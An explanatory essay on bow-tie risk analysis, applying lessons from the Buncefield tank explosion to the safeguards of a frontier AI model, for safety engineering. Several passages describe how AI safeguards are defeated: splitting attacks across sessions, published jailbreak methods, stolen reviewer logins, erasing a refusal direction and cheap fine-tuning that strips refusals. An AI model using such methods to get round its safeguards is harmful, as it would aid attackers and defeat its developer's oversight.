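# Escalation factors and barrier degradation in bow-tie analysis of AI risk

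## What a bow-tie diagram shows and how its barriers weaken

A bow-tie diagram shows on one page how people could lose control of something dangerous, what harm could follow, and which measures guard against both. The loss of control is in the middle. Lines run into it from the left, one for each possible cause, and fan out on the right to the possible harms, which gives the diagram its shape. The protective measures, or barriers, sit on these lines. A barrier may have a shorter line attached that shows what could weaken it. Most other methods of industrial risk assessment leave this out and assume that each barrier works as designed, apart from some fixed chance of failure.

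Nobody knows who drew the first bow-tie diagram. Pilkington, in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, traces the method to the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and says it was probably first called a "butterfly diagram". The earliest mention that specialists generally accept is in 1979 course notes that the British chemical company ICI presented at the University of Queensland. The method joins two older techniques, the fault tree, which works back from an event to its causes, and the event tree, which works forward to its outcomes. Few companies used it for major hazards until after the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that the industry understood its hazards far too poorly, and Shell responded by funding research at Leiden and Manchester universities and building the diagrams into its management.

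Other companies followed in the 1990s, mostly with their own private rules, and the quality of the diagrams varied widely. In 2018 the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, the professional body for the energy industry, published a common handbook, *Bow Ties in Risk Management*. American chemical engineers had set up the CCPS in 1985 after the Bhopal disaster.

### The overfilled tank

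The handbook's best-known example, a petrol storage tank that overflows, is based on a real accident. *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 03:05 the next morning, the gauge that measured the level in the tank stuck while the tank kept filling. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it was not working. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01. The fire burned for five days. The accident injured more than 40 people and killed nobody, and the courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the HSE's *Buncefield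 response*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator.

A diagram for such a tank starts with the hazard, the thing or activity that can cause harm, which here is the storage of petrol at atmospheric pressure. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper by members of the handbook's committee, asks for the hazard's scale and setting as well, because a generic hazard leads to a generic diagram. For example, "helicopters" is too vague, but "transporting people 200 miles by helicopter" to an offshore rig is about right.

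The top event comes next. It is the moment when control over the hazard is lost, which for the tank is the overflow. At that point nobody has been hurt and there is still time to act. The explosion comes later, so it belongs further to the right in the diagram.

The threats are on the left of the diagram. In this example, the threat is more petrol flowing into the tank than it has room for. A threat has to be specific and sufficient, meaning that it would cause the top event by itself if there were no barriers. "Operator error" and a neglected instrument meet neither requirement. In *Introduction to the CCPS / Energy Institute Process Safety book*, Boult and McCulloch (2017) accept "excessive flow into tank" as a threat and reject a level gauge that is overdue for maintenance.

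The consequences on the right are the worst credible outcomes if every barrier on that side failed. For the tank, the two main consequences are an explosion that kills people, if the vapour ignites, and escaped fuel that pollutes the ground and water, if it doesn't. Manton and colleagues advise teams to write down the consequences before the threats, because knowing how bad the event could be makes it easier to identify which threats matter.

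The analyst then adds prevention barriers between the threats and the top event. For the tank, these include a level alarm that an operator responds to and an independent switch that automatically shuts off the flow. Mitigation barriers go between the top event and the consequences. The obvious one is the bund, a wall around the tank that holds whatever spills.

### What counts as a barrier

A measure belongs on one of the main lines only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective prevention barrier can stop the threat by itself. The standard is looser on the right-hand side of the diagram, where Manton and colleagues give the example of a water curtain against ammonia that covers only half of the possible wind directions and cuts the impact by 70 per cent. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the handbook, explains that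 an independent barrier has no failure mode in common with the others. A barrier is auditable if somebody can check that it works and compare the result with a stated standard.

Buncefield shows why barriers are tested for independence. Tank 912 had three alarms set at different levels, all relying on the same gauge. When the gauge stuck below the lowest alarm level, none of them could sound. It would have been easy to draw these alarms as three separate barriers.

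The tests make diagrams much shorter. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper on common mistakes, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. They expect between one and five on each threat line once the tests are applied. The long version is cluttered and, more seriously, can mislead. A manager who counts 20 barriers may conclude that an accident cannot happen, when several of the 20 would fail together and others could never have stopped anything. Training, procedures and audits are commonly listed as barriers by mistake. They matter a good deal, but a training course, for example, cannot itself stop petrol from overflowing a tank.

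Active barriers, which have to respond when a threat arrives, must also detect what is going wrong, decide what to do about it and act. In the tank example, the gauge and its alarm detect the high level, and the operator decides to stop the flow and closes a valve. A valve alone only acts, so it is not a barrier, although many diagrams list it as one. The independent switch does all three jobs in hardware. A bund is passive and works simply by being there, because its designer planned for a spill in advance.

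### Escalation factors and escalation controls

The shorter lines on the diagram show escalation factors, which are conditions that defeat a barrier or make it less effective. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, attach two to the alarm barrier. The first is that the alarm has broken without anyone noticing, so detection fails. The second is that the alarm sounds but the operators do not respond as they should, so the deciding and acting fail.

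An escalation control is a measure that keeps such a factor from weakening the barrier. Maintenance and testing deal with the broken alarm. For the operators, the paper lists four controls: a display that makes the alarm easy to pick out, a defined response to it, checks that the operator is fit for work, and steps to keep the operator aware of how much depends on this barrier. Escalation controls don't have to pass the three tests, so training and procedures belong here. These controls can also weaken, and the handbook offers multi-level diagrams for tracing human error further. For ordinary use, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Escalation factor control* recommends stopping after one level.

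An escalation factor should not be drawn as a threat because, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Escalation factors* states, it cannot directly cause the top event but raises the chance that events will run on that far. For example, a stuck gauge cannot make a tank overflow if nobody is pumping petrol into it. The overflow requires both a delivery too large for the free space and a failure of the barriers that should have stopped it. CCPS makes the same point in the language of fault trees, where a barrier on a bow-tie corresponds to "demand on barrier" AND "barrier fails". The threat supplies the demand, and the escalation factor makes the failure, and therefore the top event, more likely.

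Whoever draws the diagram can therefore test a condition by imagining every barrier removed and asking whether the condition alone would still cause the top event. If it would not, it belongs on the barrier it defeats. Someone who instead enters "operator error" as a threat must then find barriers against it, and will probably write down "training" and "procedures", neither of which could stop an overflow already under way.

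The UK Civil Aviation Authority asks that an escalation factor give the cause of a barrier's failure, such as poor visibility that prevents a driver from seeing a conflict on the road. A factor that merely negates its barrier, such as "operator does not respond to alarm" under "operator responds to alarm", gives the reader no information about what to fix.

Some changes need two entries on a bow-tie diagram. For example, the amount of fuel passing through the Buncefield site had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. This left less free space in the tanks and made dangerous deliveries more likely, which belongs on the threat side. It also added to the supervisors' workload and made it harder for them to track incoming fuel, which is an escalation factor on the alarm barrier.

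The high-level switch on Tank 912 is a real example of an escalation factor and its control. The switch worked only when its test lever was horizontal. The escalation factor was that someone could leave the lever down after a test, or it could fall by itself, and either would disable the switch. The control was a padlock that held the lever horizontal. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the manufacturer never explained this to the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. This is a better control than the padlock because nobody has to remember it.

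The handbook uses the term "degradation factors". Manton and colleagues explain that the older term, "escalation factor", came from the idea that risk escalates when a barrier fails, and that the committee preferred a name for what happens to the barrier. The change has some merit. Aviation guidance from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, uses "escalation factor" for whatever weakens a barrier and "escalation" for the passage from top event to consequence, which can cause confusion. The term for the countermeasure also changed, from "safeguard" in the 2017 papers to "degradation control" in the handbook after peer review. The following sections keep the older pair, "escalation factor" and "escalation control", which the CCPS glossary lists as alternative names for the same things.

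### Inherent strength and barrier condition

A barrier may give poor protection because its design was weak, or because it was well designed but has deteriorated. Johnson and colleagues therefore distinguish inherent strength, which is how well the barrier works in the state its designers intended, from barrier condition, which is its state at a particular time compared with that design.

They explain the difference through the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each barrier is a slice of cheese and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Inherent strength corresponds to the number of holes in a slice, and condition to their size, which grows as the barrier degrades. The comparison is loose, and a year earlier Manton and colleagues had instead likened inherent strength to the size and thickness of the slice. In both versions, condition is the size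 of the holes, which changes while the plant is running.

Boult and McCulloch give a rough measure of a barrier's inherent strength by sorting barriers into four bands, according to the share of demands on which they work: more than 99.9 per cent (a probability of failure on demand below one in a thousand), more than 99 per cent, more than 90 per cent, and less than 90 per cent. Passive hardware usually ranks highest, followed by automatic systems, combinations of hardware and people, and people alone. A barrier's condition needs to be recorded separately, often as a colour, because even a highly ranked barrier gives no protection if it is switched off. The automatic switch on Tank 912 gave no protection on the night of the accident, although its type ranks above an alarm that relies on an operator to respond.

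The bunds at Buncefield were weak in both design and condition. Several lacked the strips that keep joints between concrete slabs watertight, and the sealant in those joints could not withstand fire. A diagram that simply labels the barrier "bund" would not show these design flaws. One bund was also in poor condition, as staff had seen it leaking before the accident and the leaks were still there on the night.

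A barrier's condition can deteriorate badly without anyone in charge noticing. The gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the day of the accident. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge made the site depend more on the switch, which was itself often inoperable, and that this in turn made the site depend more on the gauge. Management never examined the two together. The depot's legally required safety report described systems that did not match what went on at the site.

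Safeguards on AI systems are open to the same kind of mismatch. Developers often describe them once, when they release a model, but the model, its users and its developer all keep changing. A bow-tie diagram that was accurate at release can therefore go out of date.

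## Drawing the AI bow-tie and placing the escalation factors

An AI developer can draw a bow-tie in much the same order as the operator of a petrol tank. *How to Perform Bow Tie Analysis*, a guide from the American process-safety consultancy Primatech, divides the work into twelve steps. A team of five to eight people agrees on the purpose and scope, picks the hazard and top event from earlier studies, and then lists the consequences, threats and barriers. Next, the team adds escalation factors and their controls. It then checks the drawing for weaknesses, such as one person being responsible for too many barriers, and reviews it again when the process changes or an incident occurs.

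Primatech treats escalation factors as optional. That makes sense for a diagram that only has to explain a hazard to senior managers. A developer that wants to keep its safeguards working needs to include them, along with a record of who owns each barrier and how well it performs.

### The example

Consider a developer that sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and knows that the model can give serious help with cyberattacks. Its bow-tie has these main parts:

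| Part of the diagram | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Running a frontier model able to give serious help with cyberattacks |
| Top event | An attacker obtains enough help to carry out an attack otherwise beyond them |
| Consequences | Disruption of a hospital, a power grid or another essential service |
| Threat line 1 | A malicious user seeks help over many sessions |
| Barriers on line 1 | B1: refusal trained into the model<br>B2: a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests and answers<br>B3: staff review of flagged accounts, with suspension |
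| Threat line 2 | A new model exceeds what the developer built its safeguards for |
| Barrier on line 2 | B4: evaluation before release, with power to withhold release |

A hazard is a potential for harm, so Primatech's guidance counts "flammability" as a hazard rather than "fire". By the same rule, the hazard here is the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, not the attacks themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also treats the ability as the hazard, because both attackers and defenders can use it.

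Chin puts the central event later, when someone carries out the attack. By then the harm has begun and the developer can do little about it. Placing the event there would also make every possible victim's firewall a prevention barrier, alongside the developer's own safeguards. An event such as "the model answers a harmful request" would come too early, since many such answers leave an attacker no better off. Primatech advises choosing a point that balances the threats on one side with the consequences on the other. The moment when the attacker has enough help is a good choice, because the developer has lost control of the hazard but nobody has suffered harm yet. To define "enough", the developer has to state which attackers and attacks it has in mind, for example a person with no professional training who wants to break into a defended company network.

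The top event also determines which side a barrier belongs on. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) sketches a bow-tie whose top event is a model telling someone how to create bioweapons, and it classifies censoring the model's outputs as a reactive barrier. But an output filter works before the user reads the answer, so it belongs on the left, where B2 is.

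On threat line 1, a user who kept asking would get the help if there were no barriers. Threat line 2 needs two conditions, because a capable model causes nothing until somebody asks it for something. Primatech's rule is that conditions which can only cause the top event together should form a single threat, so the full entry is "the developer releases a model that exceeds what it built its safeguards for, and attackers use it".

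This entry also looks like a barrier failure, which Primatech says should not be listed as a threat unless it actually starts the sequence. This one does, because a new model has arrived and B4 exists to deal with it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists the same mismatch between safeguards and capabilities as a hazard in its own right. That paper uses system-theoretic process analysis, which describes a system as layers of controllers and feedback.

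### Testing the four barriers

Trained-in refusal (B1) is an active barrier because the model detects a harmful request, decides not to comply and withholds the answer. B1 is limited on this threat line because the model usually assesses only the current session. A patient user can split an attack into pieces that each look like ordinary programming, and B1 can stop that user only if at least one essential piece is recognisably harmful by itself. The team should therefore give B1 a modest rating for inherent strength on this line, even if the model refuses nearly every openly harmful request.

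The classifier (B2) is a separate program that reads requests and answers and identifies the harmful ones. Whether it is independent of B1 depends on how the developer made it. If both learned from the same examples of harmful requests, both will tend to miss the same disguised requests. Primatech would allow only one of two such barriers on the path, since drawing both "creates an illusion of safety". The developer can check for this by measuring how many of the harmful requests missed by B1 are also missed by B2. If B2 missed 5 per cent of all harmful requests in a test but 60 per cent of those B1 had missed, it would look like a strong second barrier on the diagram but stop only 40 per cent of the harmful requests that got past B1.

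Staff review (B3) suits the many-sessions threat best, because a reviewer can look at an account's whole history. However, something has to flag the account first. If the only flags come from B2, B3 depends on B2 as the three alarms on Tank 912 depended on one gauge. Flagging accounts by patterns of use, or sampling them at random, would give B3 a source of cases separate from B2. Suspending an account must also stop the person behind it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries, lists extra accounts and stolen access keys as ways users can get around a developer's limits. Finally, reviewers have to act before the attacker has enough help.

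Pre-release evaluation (B4) would fail the test if it did not include the decision to hold back a model, because an evaluation only detects danger. *Embedding safety in ML development*, an early post that applied the bow-tie to AI, lists tests for power-seeking behaviour among its preventive measures but says they are "not a barrier per se", since they identify danger without stopping it. It lists the decision not to deploy a model as a separate barrier. Together, the two form one complete barrier, just as a gauge, an operator and a valve do. Someone with the authority to hold back a release must therefore receive the results in time to do so.

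B4 is the only barrier on line 2, and Primatech warns against relying on a single barrier. B1, B2 and B3 cannot back it up, because the threat on this line is that the model has outgrown them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that, after release, the system must detect when the model exceeds its safeguards and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. A developer that built this would have a second barrier on the line.

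The developer can, in principle, audit all four barriers. It can run a fixed set of harmful requests past B1 and B2, plant test accounts in the queue for B3, and check whether B4 has ever delayed a release. But good results in these tests are weaker evidence than years of service in a chemical plant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many controls on frontier AI lack sustained evidence from deployment, and that experts have not agreed on how to allow for this. A team should therefore record the evidence for each rating, so that readers can tell a barrier that has stopped real attackers from one that has only passed a test.

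### What stays off the main lines

Safety culture, staff training and a published usage policy are not barriers, although they often appear in accounts of how an AI company manages risk. A usage policy can forbid cyberattacks, but it cannot detect or stop a malicious user who ignores it. It gives the reviewers in B3 a written rule to apply. Training helps those reviewers recognise an attack spread over many sessions, which makes it an escalation control on B3. Safety culture affects how well people run all four barriers, but it cannot itself block a request.

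Drawing escalation controls on the main lines creates a long row of barriers that gives false security. According to Primatech's *Challenges in Constructing Bow Tie Diagrams*, it also prevents readers from seeing which barrier each control supports. A control kept off the main lines still needs a clear owner, a place in the company's management system and a way to audit it.

### Wording a factor

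An entry for an escalation factor should state what happens to the barrier and why. Primatech gives the example of a dike (bund) that fails because someone left its drain valve open. The entry "Maintenance procedure not followed" is inadequate because it could lead to almost any remedy. "Mechanic does not close dike drain valve due to task overload" identifies the mechanic's workload as the problem to address.

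Wolters Kluwer's *How human factors & human error can be taken into account*, guidance from a supplier of bow-tie software, warns that "human error" is as uninformative in an escalation factor as it is in a threat. Here are three poor entries for the AI example, with possible replacements:

| Poor entry | Barrier | Better entry | Possible escalation control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refusal fails" | B1 | A customer's fine-tuning removes the refusals, because the developer does not test fine-tuned models before customers use them | Refusal tests on every fine-tuned model |
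| "Human error" | B3 | Reviewers clear accounts after reading one session, because the queue is too long for a shift | A cap on cases per reviewer, with extra staff when the queue exceeds it |
| "Racing" | B4 | Managers cut the evaluation short, because a rival's launch has brought the release date forward | A rule that an unfinished evaluation automatically moves the release date |

"Refusal fails" only restates the barrier's failure. "Human error" does not identify the person, the act or the reason. "Racing" describes the state of an industry, which no one at the developer could be responsible for fixing. Each of the better entries describes something an auditor could look for, and its control acts on the stated reason. More training for the reviewers in the second row, for example, would not shorten the queue.

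Capability growth needs two entries, as the growing flow of fuel did at Buncefield. A more capable model is the demand on B4, so it is the threat on line 2. If the model becomes too capable for the test tasks to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, capability growth is also an escalation factor on B4.

Competitive pressure is harder to place because it can weaken several barriers at once. It might shorten the evaluation, delay updates to the classifier and keep the review team small. Primatech recommends managing such broad factors outside the diagram, through audits of the management system. Koessler and Schuett call bow-ties unsuitable for competitive dynamics because the method assumes a linear chain of causes and ignores interactions. They are right that a bow-tie cannot represent a race between companies, but it can show where the race affects a particular barrier, and the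 entry in the table is meant only for that purpose.

Johnson and colleagues also allow exceptions for management issues that particularly affect a critical barrier, such as the competence of an operator who controls a heat-producing chemical reaction. Pressure on B4 is similar, since nothing else protects line 2. The broader effects can stay in the management system, as long as someone there tracks which barriers they have in common.

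Primatech's other rule is to use factors sparingly and save them for the important barriers, because every extra line makes the diagram harder to read. A factor that appears on several barriers needs to be described in full only once, and the other barriers can refer back to that description.

### When a jailbreak is a threat and when it is an escalation factor

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. It is harder to place on the diagram than an overworked reviewer. An ordinary jailbreak attempt is part of the threat, since the malicious user on line 1 expects a refusal and tries to talk the model out of it, and B1 exists to deal with this. Entering each attempt as an escalation factor would be like treating every petrol delivery as a fault in the high-level alarm.

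A published method that works widely, by contrast, is an escalation factor, because it makes B1 more likely to fail whenever somebody asks for help with an attack. The method alone would not lead to the top event if nobody wanted to attack anything.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose users make 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month and B1 fails in one of every 1,000, which gives ten failures. If attempts double, failures double to 20, but the probability of failure on demand is still 0.001. Suppose instead that attempts stay at 10,000, but someone publishes a method that works half the time, and a tenth of the attempts use it. Those 1,000 attempts produce 500 failures and the other 9,000 produce nine. The probability of failure on demand rises to about 0.05, fifty times its earlier value.

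The method belongs on B1, even though the model had this weakness on the day of its release and publication only brought it harder demands, because B1 is where the developer can respond. It can retrain the model or update the classifier, but it cannot make people forget the method. The weakness does reduce the barrier's inherent strength, so the team should lower B1's rating once it learns of the weakness. Publication may also attract users who would not otherwise have tried, in which case the team should record a higher demand on line 1 as well.

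The team needs to set a threshold for "works widely" in advance. The threshold could require that people other than the discoverer can use the method, and that it succeeds on a stated share of a fixed set of harmful requests. A trick that worked once for one user would fall below this threshold and count as a single failure of B1. If a method meets the threshold, it is recorded as an escalation factor, and the entry might read "a published method defeats refusal, because the developer takes weeks to retrain the model". The escalation controls would include watching for new methods and having a tested way to respond within days. If the method also gets past the classifier, the factor applies to B2 as well, and the two barriers have a common cause of failure.

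### Attacks aimed at the barriers

An attacker can create a threat and disable the barrier against it at the same time. In an industrial plant, by contrast, the fault that weakens a barrier is usually unrelated to the threat. For example, a valve rusts at the same rate whether or not a large delivery is coming.

*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for the gates that release excess water from a dam. The top event is loss of control over the gates, and attacks on the barriers are treated as escalation factors. The diagram shows the defences as separate, but they depend on the same control network, so an intruder there could disable the intrusion detection, send the controller false water levels and suppress the operators' alarms.

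The study is a desk exercise on a representative system, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed. It also describes a real attack from April 2025, in which hackers got past a weak password and opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam. Water flowed for four hours before the operators regained control. The study's list of preventive barriers includes operator training and maintenance schedules, which would fail the tests for a barrier.

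The malicious user in the AI example can also be the source of an escalation factor. They might try different disguises until one gets past both B1 and B2, or steal a reviewer's login and clear their own account. The team could record the theft on B3 as "an attacker clears flags with a stolen login, because the review tool asks only for a password", with a second login check as the control. When testing whether barriers are independent, the team should therefore consider whether one piece of knowledge or one stolen credential would defeat two barriers together, as well as whether the barriers share equipment.

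Frempong-Kore and colleagues add that an intruder could change the water readings gradually and keep them within plausible limits, so no alarm sounds. A user who makes every session look ordinary does much the same. A detailed bow-tie would help such people because it lists the weak points of each barrier. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to protect some of these diagrams very well. A developer could publish a version without the escalation factors and show the full one only to its own staff and auditors.

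### Escalation factors in earlier AI bow-ties

Most published AI bow-ties do not record what could weaken their barriers. Koessler and Schuett, who recommended the method to AI companies in 2023, mention escalation factors only in a step reserved for "more sophisticated versions", and neither of their two examples includes any. One example is about a model that copies itself. In the other, users bypass safeguards such as rate limits, which cap how much each user can use the model. That bypass is a barrier failure, but it is placed in the middle of the diagram, where the loss of control over a hazard should be.

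*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example about people losing control of a powerful AI agent, with barriers on both sides but no escalation factors. Its preventive barriers are limits on computing power, red teaming (in which testers attack their own system) and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. Only the limits on computing power could stop anything by themselves. The other two detect problems and would need someone with the authority to act on the results, as B4 has. Gipiškis and colleagues also count red teaming as a preventive barrier. The example from Touzet and colleagues is understandably brief, since it is one entry in a table that compares techniques, and a loss-of-control bow-tie from June 2026 goes further by attaching numbers to its paths. A separate objection, that the bow-tie method misses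 gradual drift, applies with or without escalation factors.

*Embedding safety in ML development* came closer than these, with a note on "how this barrier fails" for most of its barriers. Many of the notes describe weak designs, such as a system that is supposed to stop at a good-enough result but may maximise anyway. One describes a true escalation factor. A legal limit on the computing power used in training becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Another note says that a company will find it hard to withhold a model after the effort of developing it, which is close to the pressure on B4. The post does not suggest controls for any of these failures.

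People who build AI products can name such conditions. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM and had them draw a bow-tie for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The exercise followed Koessler and Schuett and covered causes, consequences and the controls on each side. Elsewhere in the interviews, nine developers described putting off safeguards because of time pressure, especially when products or models changed faster than the team could evaluate and add new safeguards. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of risks in parts that other teams had built or that fell outside their role. Twenty-two mentioned engineering costs, which continued after release because the safeguards needed upkeep. The proportions may differ at other companies. Many of these answers describe why a safeguard arrives late or falls out of date, but the bow-tie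 exercise had no step for adding such escalation factors.

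## Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Companies use it to fit a general model to their own work, such as answering customers in a house style. It can also act as an escalation factor on B1 by weakening the model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

### How developers train refusal in, and why it comes out

A model first learns from a vast body of text, which gives it broad abilities but doesn't train it to refuse requests, so developers add refusals later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods in a report on safeguards. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also have people, or another model working from written principles, compare possible answers, and then train the model towards the better ones. These methods change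 how the model responds to requests but don't remove what it learned earlier about attacking a network.

The change inside the model is small. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each model they found a single direction, a particular pattern in its internal activity, that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and otherwise left it working much as before. They could also make the model refuse harmless requests by adding the direction, and one model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

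Later work complicates this result but gives no reason to think B1 is stronger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. Each set had its own refusal direction. When the safety direction was removed, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, while refusal rates on the sets unrelated to safety remained at roughly 30 to 50 per cent.

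A model with a low refusal rate may have lost the ability to recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. To distinguish between these possibilities, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, built a simple detector that uses a model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. At the last word of the request, the detector worked as well on every fine-tuned version as on the original, even on one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the first word of the answer, however, the models' internal activity for harmful requests had become more like their activity for harmless ones, and this shift was largest where refusals had weakened most.

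The models could therefore still distinguish the requests, but they refused less. This is plausibly because fine-tuning data consists of answers, so every example trains the model to start answering. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the drift causes the loss of refusals or only accompanies it.

### Three routes to a model that no longer refuses

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed early on how little training it takes to remove refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

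| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten examples with no harmful content, designed to make the model obedient | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

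Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The figures for the disguised examples are the highest that Qi and colleagues obtained across several training lengths.

A developer's options depend on who does the fine-tuning and why. Anyone can download an open-weight model and deliberately train it to stop refusing, with no one monitoring them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Many attackers would not need to do the training themselves, because other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

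A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service has less freedom, because the customer uploads data while the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting model on its own computers. The GPT-3.5 Turbo figures show how weak this arrangement was in 2023. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing and expected it to make changes, so a diagram for a current service should not reuse those figures.

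Accidental loss involves no attacker at the training stage, and the recent evidence on it is much better. Cao and colleagues trained their eight models, of 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five ordinary data sets. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Data sets of general instructions and answers weakened refusals most often. Across the seven models in the main experiment, Alpaca weakened them in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusals, but the mathematics problems raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points.

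Results from fine-tuning on mathematics problems do not support declaring some kinds of data safe. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests after such fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after standard fine-tuning on the same problems. The two studies measured safety differently and may have trained the model differently, and either could explain the different results. Customers' training choices will vary at least as much as those in the two studies.

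These experiments leave out the largest models, and Cao and colleagues' behavioural findings do not cover models that reason before they answer. AI judges rather than people labelled the answers. A frontier developer should therefore treat accidental loss of refusals as likely enough to need a control, and measure the loss on its own models.

### What releasing the weights does to the diagram

Suppose the developer in the running example published its model's weights instead of selling access. The classifier (B2) and staff review (B3) work only on requests that pass through the developer's computers. An attacker who runs a downloaded copy sends no requests there, so both barriers come off threat line 1. A company that hosts the model for others could add its own classifier and reviewers, but the attacker can avoid that company.

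B1 remains in the weights, but an attacker can now take as long as they need to train it out. Although B1 may still deter a casual user, it can't by itself stop a determined one, so it fails the test for a barrier. That leaves no barriers on Line 1 between a capable attacker and the top event.

The developer also loses its options on line 2. If it finds after release that the model exceeds its safeguards, it cannot restrict the copies people already have. The decision to release, B4, becomes the developer's last chance to prevent the top event. Theft of the weights would have the same effect without a release decision, so this version of the diagram is worth drawing even for a closed model.

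Test scores do not show this difference. British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to the technology news site TechInformed. One part of the tests used 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on any of them, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average, so Kimi K3 looks safer on scores alone.

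But the agencies had switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. A weaker model with no working barriers can be more dangerous to a poorly defended target than a stronger model with its safeguards on.

### Controls for a fine-tuning service

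A developer that runs the fine-tuning itself can screen the data first, which protects against customers who upload openly harmful examples. The Frontier Model Forum describes using classifiers to detect such content, or instructions meant to undermine safeguards, so that the developer can filter the data, send doubtful cases to a person or reject the whole set. The Forum also suggests screening customers.

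Classifiers vary widely in how much harmful data they catch. Qi and colleagues tried several on 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21 per cent of the answers, and the screening built into the fine-tuning service flagged none of the examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. A developer today should therefore be able to catch openly harmful data.

Screening fails when the data contains nothing recognizably harmful. The tools Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged none of the ten disguised examples. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets would also pass, and should, since a customer who uses them has done nothing wrong. Screening also requires inspecting data that customers may consider confidential.

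Re-testing is the main protection against accidental loss of refusals. The developer gives the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and withholds the new version if refusals have fallen too far. Because the test is run on the finished model, it can catch a loss of refusals whatever the training data looked like.

The developer has to do this after every job, even when a customer repeats an old one. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random starting point. The three results differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, some runs crossed the 10-point line and others did not. A customer who reruns an approved job on the same data could therefore get a model that refuses noticeably less.

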